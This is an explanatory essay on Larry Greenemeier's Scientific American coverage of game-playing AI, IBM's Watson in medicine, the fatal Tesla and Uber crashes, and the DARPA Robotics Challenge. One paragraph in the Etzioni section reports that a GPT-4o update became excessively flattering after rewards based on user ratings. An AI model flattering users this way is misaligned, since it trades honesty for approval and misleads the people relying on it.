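# Larry Greenemeier's reporting on AI, robots and autonomous weapons for Scientific American

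## Who Larry Greenemeier is, and his reports on machines that play games

Larry Greenemeier is a journalist who covered technology for the US magazine Scientific American from 2008 or earlier until at least the summer of 2018. Before that he reported on information security for InformationWeek, a trade magazine, according to the biography in World Science Festival's *Larry Greenemeier*. He was associate editor of technology at Scientific American, which describes his beat as biotech, computers, military technology, nanotech and robots.

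His online archive has at least 1,200 entries, and AI is a small part of it. Of 24 entries from around the end of 2008, one is about AI (robots in warehouses), while others cover a bat disease, an iPhone prayer book and the tracking of Santa Claus by radar. In 24 consecutive entries from early 2012, there is almost nothing about AI. The share rose toward the end, and ten of his newest 24 entries, all from 2018, deal with AI, robots or automated vehicles, although that count includes one robot story twice.

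He worked mostly in three forms. His edited interviews had a few paragraphs of introduction followed by questions and answers with a single expert. His news analyses set a company's announcement beside comments from academics who had no part in the work. He also gave a weekly one-minute audio commentary in *60-Second Tech*. In all three forms, most of the opinions come from the people he quotes. PBS News' *Larry Greenemeier, Scientific American* lists some of his articles that PBS NewsHour also ran. The newest piece in the archive, Scientific American's *IKEA-Building Robot Conquers Touchy-Feely Challenge*, appeared in the August 2018 issue.

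### Deep Blue and search

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Twenty years later Greenemeier interviewed Murray Campbell, the AI specialist on the team that built the computer, for Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. Campbell explains well how AI worked before programs learned most of their skill from data.

Deep Blue relied on search. A search program lists the legal moves in a position, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own replies to those, building a tree of possible moves. The tree soon becomes too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula based on features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. It then works backwards through the tree, choosing the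 move with the best score at its own turns and assuming the reply that is worst for the program at the opponent's turns. *Student of Games*, a paper on game-playing algorithms, traces this approach from the minimax theorem, a result in game theory, to Deep Blue.

Campbell described the machine as a hybrid. Its general-purpose processors did part of the calculation and passed the more complex parts to custom chess chips, which worked out possible moves and sent back values. The 1997 version examined 100 million to 200 million positions a second. It looked six to eight pairs of moves ahead (a pair is one move by white and one by black), and in some situations 20 pairs or more.

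Speed alone would not have been enough. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so six pairs of moves, or 12 single moves, make about 35¹² possible sequences, or around 3 × 10¹⁸. A machine checking 200 million a second would need more than 500 years to examine them all. Chess programs avoid most of this work by abandoning a line as soon as they find a reply that makes it worse than an option they already have. In the best case, this cuts the number to near its square root, a few billion positions, which a machine of Deep Blue's speed can search in under half a minute.

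Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in Philadelphia in 1996, though it won one game there. For the rematch, Campbell said, IBM roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed with new hardware and added chess knowledge to the chips, so that they recognised more patterns and scored positions more accurately. Grandmasters, Joel Benjamin in particular, chose opening moves for the machine to store and played against it to find its weaknesses. The team could not easily fix all of these weaknesses, because part of the program was built into the chips.

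The machine relied on its speed and on chess knowledge supplied by people. It used very little machine learning, in which a program improves from data or experience instead of following only hand-written rules. Campbell said such methods were too primitive in those years to help much with games.

Even with these improvements, Campbell thought a draw was the most likely result, and he still expected one going into the last game. Deep Blue won the 1997 match by two games to one, with three draws. Campbell remembers a close match that one game decided, though it is popularly remembered as a machine overwhelming a champion.

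By 2017 IBM was working with neural networks, which are machine-learning models made of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths are adjusted in training. A network has millions of these adjustable numbers, and no engineer chose any of them individually. Campbell asked how anyone can trust a recommendation from a system that cannot explain it. He had doctors in mind, and he suggested training systems on examples of good explanations.

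Something like his suggestion has since come true, because language models now explain their answers fluently on request. But a fluent explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Another line of work looks inside the network instead. In 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* described a method for extracting chess concepts that AlphaZero, a self-taught program, had learned and people had not. The paper treats chess as a convenient test bed because centuries of recorded games show what humans know and ratings measure skill precisely. Medicine has neither advantage to the same degree, so Campbell's question is still open in the field where he most wanted an answer.

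Campbell also told Greenemeier that people and computers together are better than either alone, and that this was "definitely true in chess". That may have been true for some years after Deep Blue, but chess engines are now so far ahead of every human player that a human partner can add little.

### Watson, from quiz show to hospital

IBM's next public contest came in February 2011, and Greenemeier covered it as it happened. Its Watson computer played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants race to buzz in with a response to a clue. Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's great champions. Greenemeier called the event IBM's "latest high-tech publicity stunt" in the first sentence of his Scientific American preview, *Oh, the humanity*.

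He then described, based on IBM's account, how Watson would answer. The system first analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer it called for. It had no internet connection, so it searched millions of pages of stored books, encyclopedias and other documents for candidates, then ran a range of tests on the evidence to give each one a level of confidence. If its confidence in the top candidate was high enough, Watson tried to buzz in. Greenemeier identified language as the main difficulty, since *Jeopardy!* clues are full of puns, whereas chess has a limited set of possibilities.

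David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Communications of the ACM that the breakthrough was in how his team had combined language processing, information retrieval, knowledge representation, machine learning and reasoning.

Greenemeier also informally polled 26 of his colleagues, and half expected a human to win. One dismissed Watson as "brute-force computing at its best" and said its reasoning had nothing to do with the way people reason. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Greenemeier's two posts give different ranges for the margins his colleagues guessed, but the real margin of $53,147 was far outside both.

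The day after the final, Greenemeier reported in Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* that IBM planned to combine its winning system, Watson, with speech recognition from Nuance Communications, and that two medical schools would supply expertise. A doctor would ask a question aloud, and Watson would search reference works, earlier cases and recent journals, then answer with a confidence score. The product "could be ready in as soon as 18 months", or August 2012 at the earliest.

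Greenemeier interviewed John Kelly, the director of IBM Research, in November 2013 for Scientific American's *Will IBM’s Watson Usher in a New Era of Cognitive Computing?* Two hospitals had started testing the revamped Watson the month before. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted help with matching patients to clinical trials and adjusting their treatment. The Cleveland Clinic's medical college wanted students to explore difficult cases with Watson and see how it reached its conclusions. Kelly explained that Watson first took in medical journals, health records and doctors' notes. Its trainers then gave it cases whose treatment and outcome they already knew, asked it for the best diagnosis or therapy, and compared its answer with what had happened. Kelly said that over many cases Watson learned which sources to trust.

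Patient records often lack the right answers that this method needs for training, a problem the published interview does not cover. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one right answer, usually written down somewhere, but a patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received. It cannot show whether another treatment would have worked better.

Greenemeier's framing was also generous. He wrote in his introduction, without attribution, that programmable machines would someday give way to "cognitive systems" that draw inferences in a way that mimics the human brain. "Cognitive computing" was IBM's marketing term, and Ferrucci described Watson as a combination of many techniques, which does not sound like a brain. Kelly distinguished Watson from "neuromorphic" hardware, which does try to imitate one. He pointed out that the *Jeopardy!* machine drew 85,000 watts, while a brain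 uses about 20.

Greenemeier was more guarded two months later in *Brainy Watson Computer to Tackle Cancer and Other Medical Research*, which covered IBM's new Watson business unit, in which the company was investing more than $1 billion. He repeated IBM chief executive Ginni Rometty's claim that Watson learns rather than being programmed. He also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that IBM had at times struggled to make Watson work as promised when adapting it to each customer's needs.

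That paragraph was the best guide to what followed. M. D. Anderson shelved its project after spending about $62 million, according to a University of Texas audit that became public in early 2017. The center never used the system to treat patients. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. In the 2017 anniversary interview, Campbell still presented Watson's analysis of radiology images as a sign of progress, and Greenemeier did not mention M. D. Anderson in his printed questions.

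### AlphaGo Zero and self-play

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory and the other's stones. A typical position has a couple of hundred legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for scoring a position. The classical search methods that had worked for chess therefore never reached superhuman strength in Go, as *Student of Games* recounts, and researchers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its search tree by simulating many continuations of the game.

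DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, combined this kind of search with neural networks. Its program AlphaGo first trained on millions of moves by human experts and then improved by playing against itself. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie by three games to none in May 2017. That October, in Scientific American's *AI versus AI*, Greenemeier reported on a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had trained without any human games.

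AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program is rewarded for good outcomes such as winning a game. For any position, its single neural network gave a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who would win. Both outputs were worthless at first because the network's settings were random. The program played whole games against itself, using the network to guide a search that looked ahead and found somewhat better moves than the network had proposed. Training then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices and its forecast *v* came closer to the actual result *z* (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), shrinking the squared error (*z* − *v*)². The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, according to Discover's *The AI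 That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.

The main result Greenemeier reported was that AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessor in all 100 games they played. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, DeepMind's 2017 paper in *Nature*, identifies that predecessor as AlphaGo Lee, the exact version that had defeated Lee Sedol in 2016, and says the match took place after AlphaGo Zero had trained for 72 hours. Greenemeier's opening paragraph moves straight from the victory over Ke Jie to this match, so a reader could easily conclude that the loser was the program that had beaten Ke Jie. That program, AlphaGo Master, was much stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero needed 21 days of training to overtake it.

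The hardware figures also need correcting. Greenemeier wrote that AlphaGo Zero's training involved four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's specialised chips for neural networks, against 48 for the version that beat Lee. In the *Nature* paper, those numbers describe the machines on which the two programs played their match, not the computing power used in training. The saving did not come from learning without human games, since AlphaGo Master, which had learned from human games, also ran on four TPUs. DeepMind (2017) attributed the efficiency gains to better hardware and, more recently, better algorithms.

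AlphaGo Zero is still far stronger than any human player. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The scale converts a gap in rating into a chance of winning, and this gap, taken at face value, gives the best human about one win in 1,600 games. Jon Fildes, a DeepMind spokesperson, told Greenemeier that the program had also discovered new *joseki*, the standard sequences of play in the corners. Human players have since learned from such programs. The same study cites research that found more innovation and better moves in human games between 2018 and 2021.

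Greenemeier also quoted DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver, who hoped that similar techniques might help with structured problems such as protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. But AlphaFold used a different technique, learning from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

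### Oren Etzioni's doubts

Greenemeier asked Oren Etzioni for an outside opinion. Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, and Greenemeier had interviewed him a year earlier about fears of dangerous AI. Etzioni called AlphaGo Zero "a very impressive technical result" and thought it a good sign for AI's mastery of games. He was proved right within weeks, when DeepMind published *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) in December. The paper describes AlphaZero, a program that started from random play and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. Deep Blue's successors had reached that level in chess only after decades of human refinement.

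Etzioni did not think any of this taught us much about general intelligence. Programs like AlphaGo Zero were narrow AI, systems that do one kind of task well and cannot carry that skill over to others. He contrasted them with a goal close to what other researchers call human-level AI, a system that matches people across the broad range of mental tasks. He predicted that "this approach won't work" on problems with less structure than a board game, such as robotics and understanding human language, because the range of possible situations is more complex and there is no clear objective function. An objective function is a rule that scores how well the program has done. No rule determines whether a paragraph is good in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won.

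If "this approach" means learning from nothing, with no human examples, Etzioni is still right about language, since every leading language model begins by learning to predict enormous quantities of human writing. But if it means reinforcement learning, he was wrong, and this was clear by 2025. In January of that year the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that gained much of its skill in mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning. The training rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known one or when its code passed a set of tests. DeepSeek trained a related model, R1-Zero, without the usual stage of worked examples, though it too had first learned from human text. Other laboratories have taken the same kind of training much further, and language models in 2026 prove new mathematical theorems.

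These successes fit Etzioni's reasoning better than his conclusion. Mathematics and programming are the parts of language use where a computer can check the answer, so they have a clear objective function. He seems to have underestimated how much useful work has such a function.

Advice, essays and conversation have no such check, so developers use a substitute. They collect people's judgements of different replies, train a second model to predict those judgements, and reward the language model for replies that the second model rates highly. The method works well enough that chatbots depend on it, but it also fails in the way one would expect from Etzioni's argument, because the second model's score only approximates quality. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down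 ratings had probably contributed.

Robotics shows a similar split. Engineers now routinely train legged robots to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a program can easily measure whether the robot kept its speed and stayed upright. Robots have been slower to master skilled work with their hands. The robot in Greenemeier's last piece for Scientific American assembled the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but its builders in Singapore had programmed it with conventional code instead of machine learning. Robots of 2025 and 2026 learn many such tasks, mostly by imitating human demonstrations first and then improving through reinforcement learning. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that letting its robots learn from their own attempts more than doubled their rate of work on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso.

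## The fatal Tesla and Uber crashes

Greenemeier reported on two fatal crashes of automated cars, one in 2016 and one in 2018. The first car, a Tesla, had driver assistance, which steers and brakes but requires a human driver to keep watching the road and remain responsible. The second was a self-driving car, designed to do all the driving on certain routes, which Uber was testing with an employee in the driver's seat in case it failed. He wrote both articles within days of the news, using company statements, police remarks and telephone calls to academics. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent more than a year on each crash and published far more than he could have known when he wrote.

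### The Tesla crash in Florida

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was heading east on a Florida highway with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on. A tractor-trailer coming the other way turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer without braking and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed the driver, who was alone. The crash became widely known only at the end of June, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, announced an investigation. Greenemeier's report, *Deadly Tesla Crash Exposes Confusion over Automated Driving*, came out on 8 July.

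Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky". Ragunathan Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a veteran of its self-driving car project, took this to mean that the car's computer vision was probably at fault. Computer vision software finds objects in camera images and classifies them, for example as cars or pedestrians. Greenemeier explained that, to work quickly, it generally uses cameras with a resolution of about two megapixels, far lower than a phone's. Rajkumar said high reliability required combining two or more sensors. Cameras are usually combined with radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which uses laser pulses.

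The Tesla did have both a camera and radar, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Rajkumar's advice was sound, but a second sensor does not guarantee fewer misses, because the result depends on how the software combines the two. The Tesla would brake automatically for an object it could not classify as a vehicle only if both sensors detected it. If two independent sensors each miss 10 percent of obstacles, a car that brakes when either one detects something will miss 1 percent, while a car that waits for both will miss 19 percent. Engineers may still prefer the second rule because it produces fewer false alarms, and braking hard for nothing on a highway is also dangerous.

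Mobileye, which supplied Tesla's camera technology, gave the explanation that has held up best. It told reporters that it had not designed its current emergency braking for "a laterally crossing vehicle" and would not offer this ability until 2018. The NTSB came to the same conclusion about the Tesla and found no record that the car had identified the truck. NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. None of the dozen manufacturers it surveyed said that their emergency braking through the 2016 model year was meant to handle crossing traffic.

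The bright sky that Tesla cited may still have played a part. A witness said that sun glare was not a problem, and the sun was high and behind the car, but a white trailer can blend into a pale sky without glare. Tesla's account made the crash sound like bad luck, but by Mobileye's account, nobody should have expected the car to brake for a crossing truck in any light. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash on 1 March 2019 in which a Tesla Model 3 struck another truck crossing a Florida highway, and that driver also died. By then Tesla had replaced Mobileye's technology with its own.

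### Why the driver did not react

Steven Shladover, who worked on automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley, told Greenemeier that the crash had been inevitable because the technology was limited and many users did not know its limits. He partly blamed names like "autopilot" and "self-driving" for encouraging people to think a system is more capable than it is. Germany's transport minister made a similar complaint about Tesla's branding, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*.

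The car's data show how much this driver trusted it. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, during which it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. His last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, nearly two minutes before the crash. The truck and the car could have been in view of each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits, but it could not establish why he was inattentive. He can hardly have missed the instruction to keep his hands on the wheel, which the car displayed seven times during the trip. He probably had a better reason to trust Autopilot than its name. A month earlier, he had posted a video in which it steered him clear of a truck that cut into his lane. Someone with that experience may well think the warnings are overcautious.

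The Board named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable causes. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting the car driver stop paying attention to the road for long periods. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let him use it on roads with cross traffic. The car monitored his attention by measuring the turning force of his hands on the wheel, a poor measure because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. Tesla shortened the time before warnings in September 2016. General Motors' hands-free system, which Greenemeier had listed as due in 2017, used a camera to track the position of the driver's head. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's warnings, after NHTSA found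 its safeguards against misuse inadequate.

According to Scientific American, Google had already abandoned partial automation in 2013 to work on cars that would do all the driving. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving project of Google's parent company, had told Congress in March 2016 that the company's tests had shown it could not rely on people to switch between driving and not driving once the car encouraged them to relax. Greenemeier did well to include this. It suggests that better warnings and a more modest name would have been of limited help, because the difficulty lies in asking people to watch a machine when they rarely have to intervene. Oren Etzioni, whom Greenemeier interviewed, did not draw Urmson's conclusion and preferred cars that keep a human driver.

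### The 94 percent figure

Greenemeier explained the industry's interest in automation by citing NHTSA's statement that 94 percent of crashes "can be tied back to human choice or error". This number does not show that removing the driver would remove nearly all crashes, although supporters of self-driving cars, who have used it for years, have often suggested that it does.

The figure comes from a survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events, and assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of cases. In its summary, NHTSA warned against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. If a driver brakes too late at a badly designed junction, the crash counts as driver error and the statistic leaves out the junction's design. The Florida crash would probably count as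 driver error too, since a truck driver failed to yield, although the NTSB found that Autopilot's design had contributed.

In Senate testimony after its Uber investigation, the NTSB still said that the large majority of road deaths could be "directly linked to human error". But in January 2022 its new chair, Jennifer Homendy, asked the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94 percent figure, because it relieved carmakers, road designers and regulators of their share of responsibility.

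A second problem is that a computer would not always avoid a crash that a person caused. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, estimated that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if their sole advantages were better perception and never being drunk or asleep. The rest involved errors such as driving too fast for the conditions or, as Uber's car did, misjudging what a person would do. A self-driving car avoids those errors only if its makers program it to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

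### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian reported killed by a self-driving car. Scientific American published Greenemeier's article *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology's Blind Spots* within days.

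Two of its facts were wrong. Greenemeier gave the speed as 38 mph in a 35 mph zone, figures the police chief had given the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The limit was 45 mph, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was not speeding, since it approached at just under that limit and hit her at 39 mph. The 35 mph figure may have come from the road just before, because the car sped up from 35 mph in response to a higher limit about ten seconds before impact.

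Greenemeier's more serious error was writing that the car's sensors "apparently did not detect the victim". The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the car hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Greenemeier did hedge, and Rajkumar gave him a reason for doubt. Rajkumar was rightly puzzled by the reported failure, because darkness might have stopped the cameras from detecting her but should not have affected the lidar and radar.

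| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
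| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, but braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator takes the wheel |

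The slight loss of speed before the emergency had nothing to do with Herzberg, since the car was preparing for a right turn ahead.

The changing labels kept the software from predicting Herzberg's path correctly. A program needs an object's position at two or more moments to estimate its velocity. Each time Uber's system changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg was walking steadily toward the car's lane, but the software repeatedly had only one position for her and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to give her a history, the system predicted that she would continue along the road, as a vehicle or bicycle in that lane normally would. Uber had also not programmed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

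The system placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then the car did not brake for her. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. If a situation required more, the system delayed braking for one second. Uber added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It also gave the human operator time to take over, but no sound told the operator that it had begun. After that second, the system calculated that the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

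That last choice is hard to defend. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from her. Stopping from 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) at 7 metres per second squared takes 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, so the car would still have hit her. But braking at that rate all the way would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because brakes take a moment to build up force and Uber limited how fast they could do so.

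The Volvo also had its own factory-installed emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked, but in tests with a dummy on a closed course, the car also stopped in time or slowed sharply.

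### The human as backup

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent about a third of the time looking toward the bottom of the centre console.

Gary Marchant, a professor of law and emerging technologies at Arizona State University, told Greenemeier that an operator has to take control before the car meets a situation it cannot handle. He argued that taking over at the last minute is unlikely to prevent a crash, because most accidents are sudden and unexpected. He was right about cases where the operator waits for the car's alert before taking over. In this crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

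But this accident was less sudden than he assumed. The NTSB worked out that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The street lighting was good enough to see her, and nothing blocked the view.

Uber had good evidence that its main safeguard, the human operator, was unreliable. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in self-driving mode. Research on automation complacency has found that people monitor a machine less well when it seldom fails, so each improvement to the machine makes its human backup less dependable. Uber originally put two people in each car, but moved to one in the autumn of 2017, after a new tablet had simplified logging events. This let it run more cars. It also had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, from the recordings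 it did check, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and fired half of them.

The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Rajkumar told Greenemeier that people who worked on self-driving cars had always dreaded such an accident, but that road testing had to continue. He said that simulation helps but cannot reproduce all the unpredictable situations of real traffic, and that the technology could eventually save many lives. His argument is reasonable in general, and the Board did not ask for an end to road tests. It wanted companies to submit safety plans and states to review them before granting permits.

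The Tempe crash is weak evidence for his view, though. It is predictable that a pedestrian will sometimes cross in the middle of a block. Uber's operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history and account for jaywalkers. In a simulation of the crash, the car then braked in time. Uber could have tested for this before using public roads. It resumed road tests in December 2018 with two people in each car and a limit of 25 mph, and sold its self-driving division two years later.

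### Who is liable

Shortly before the Uber article, Greenemeier also published *Intelligent to a Fault* in Scientific American, an interview about legal responsibility for AI with Nicolas Economou, chief executive of the legal software company H5. Economou said that liability for a car crash depends on how much control the driver has. If the driver has none, he expected more of the liability to fall on the manufacturer and its suppliers. When the driver has more control, he said, the question gets more complicated, and one has to ask whose decision led to the crash.

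In the Uber case, nearly all the criminal blame fell on the operator. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the television show was playing on a different phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame for sending her out alone. The Board's evidence gives that argument some support, and the outcome was lenient on the company.

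A civil jury divided responsibility differently in a Tesla case. In 2019 a driver in Florida who was using Autopilot bent down to get his phone, and his Model S ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside a parked car. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

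Shladover's complaint about names has also reached the courts. Buyers are suing Tesla over its promises of "self-driving" cars, and the company has asked a federal appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Some crashes first look like Autopilot failures but have another cause. In a recent one in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

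Economou also asked whether a person could be more liable for choosing to drive if self-driving cars become clearly safer, a possibility that sounded remote in 2018. The question recalls the *T. J. Hooper* case of the 1930s, in which an American court held a company liable for barges lost in a storm, partly because its boats lacked radios that would have received a weather warning.

The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo, the company that grew out of the Google project Urmson had led. In 2025 Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano reported on 56.7 million miles that its taxis had driven with nobody at the wheel. The taxis had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The study was too small to show whether the taxis cause fewer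 deaths. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, average drivers would have had fewer than one over that distance.

Waymo's record also does not show that other companies' cars are safe. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then misclassified the collision and pulled over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business the following year.

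## Robots for disasters and war, and the call to ban autonomous weapons

The self-driving cars of the 2010s grew out of three races that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. In 2012 the agency began the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a similar contest for robots that could work in disasters. In the spring of 2015, Greenemeier previewed its final round in *Fukushima Disaster Inspires Better Emergency-Response Robots*.

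### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the emergency generators that powered the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three weeks of meltdowns, explosions and radiation leaks followed. Robots went to help, but people did the most dangerous work. Greenemeier explained that emergency robots had long been about as mobile and dexterous as a one-year-old child and could usually do only one task at a time. They also needed radiation shielding, which contributed to communication failures that at times left them without instructions.

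Machines from the American companies iRobot and Honeywell eventually helped to assess the damage and clean up. Greenemeier had covered one of them, iRobot's PackBot, in *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear*. PackBots first entered the reactor buildings on 17 April, more than five weeks after the tsunami.

For the contest, DARPA deliberately degraded the link between each robot and its operators. The operators sat in a garage far from the course and saw only what the robot's sensors sent them. Teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, without recharging the robot or using a safety rope. A team lost ten minutes if its robot fell and could not get up. Greenemeier expected 25 teams, but Pellerin (2015) reports in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* that 23 competed in California that June. Each team had two tries, and its better run counted.

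DRC-HUBO, from the South Korean university KAIST, won the $2 million prize, finishing all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Running Man, from a Florida research institute, took 50:26, and Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP took 55:15. Tanya Lewis of Live Science, not Greenemeier, wrote Scientific American's report on the results, *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*. IEEE Spectrum described the winning run task by task.

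| Task | DRC-HUBO's time | How it did the task |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a small vehicle | Just over 1 minute | Steered with one hand and pressed a lever connected to the accelerator |
| Get out of the vehicle | Under 4 minutes | Pulled itself up by the frame, then half fell out |
| Open a door and go through | Under 2 minutes | Stayed on its knees, which had wheels |
| Turn a valve | About 3 minutes | Made two full turns, though one was enough |
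| Cut a hole in a wall | About 11 minutes | Picked up a drill and cut where the operators had marked |
| Surprise task: move a plug to another socket | 13½ minutes | Missed the socket, then corrected itself |
| Get past rubble | Under 5 minutes | Rolled through it, using its feet as a plough |
| Climb stairs | Under 7 minutes | Went up backwards, with its torso turned so that it could see its feet |

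The drill and the plug together took more than half of the time. Both required careful work with the hands.

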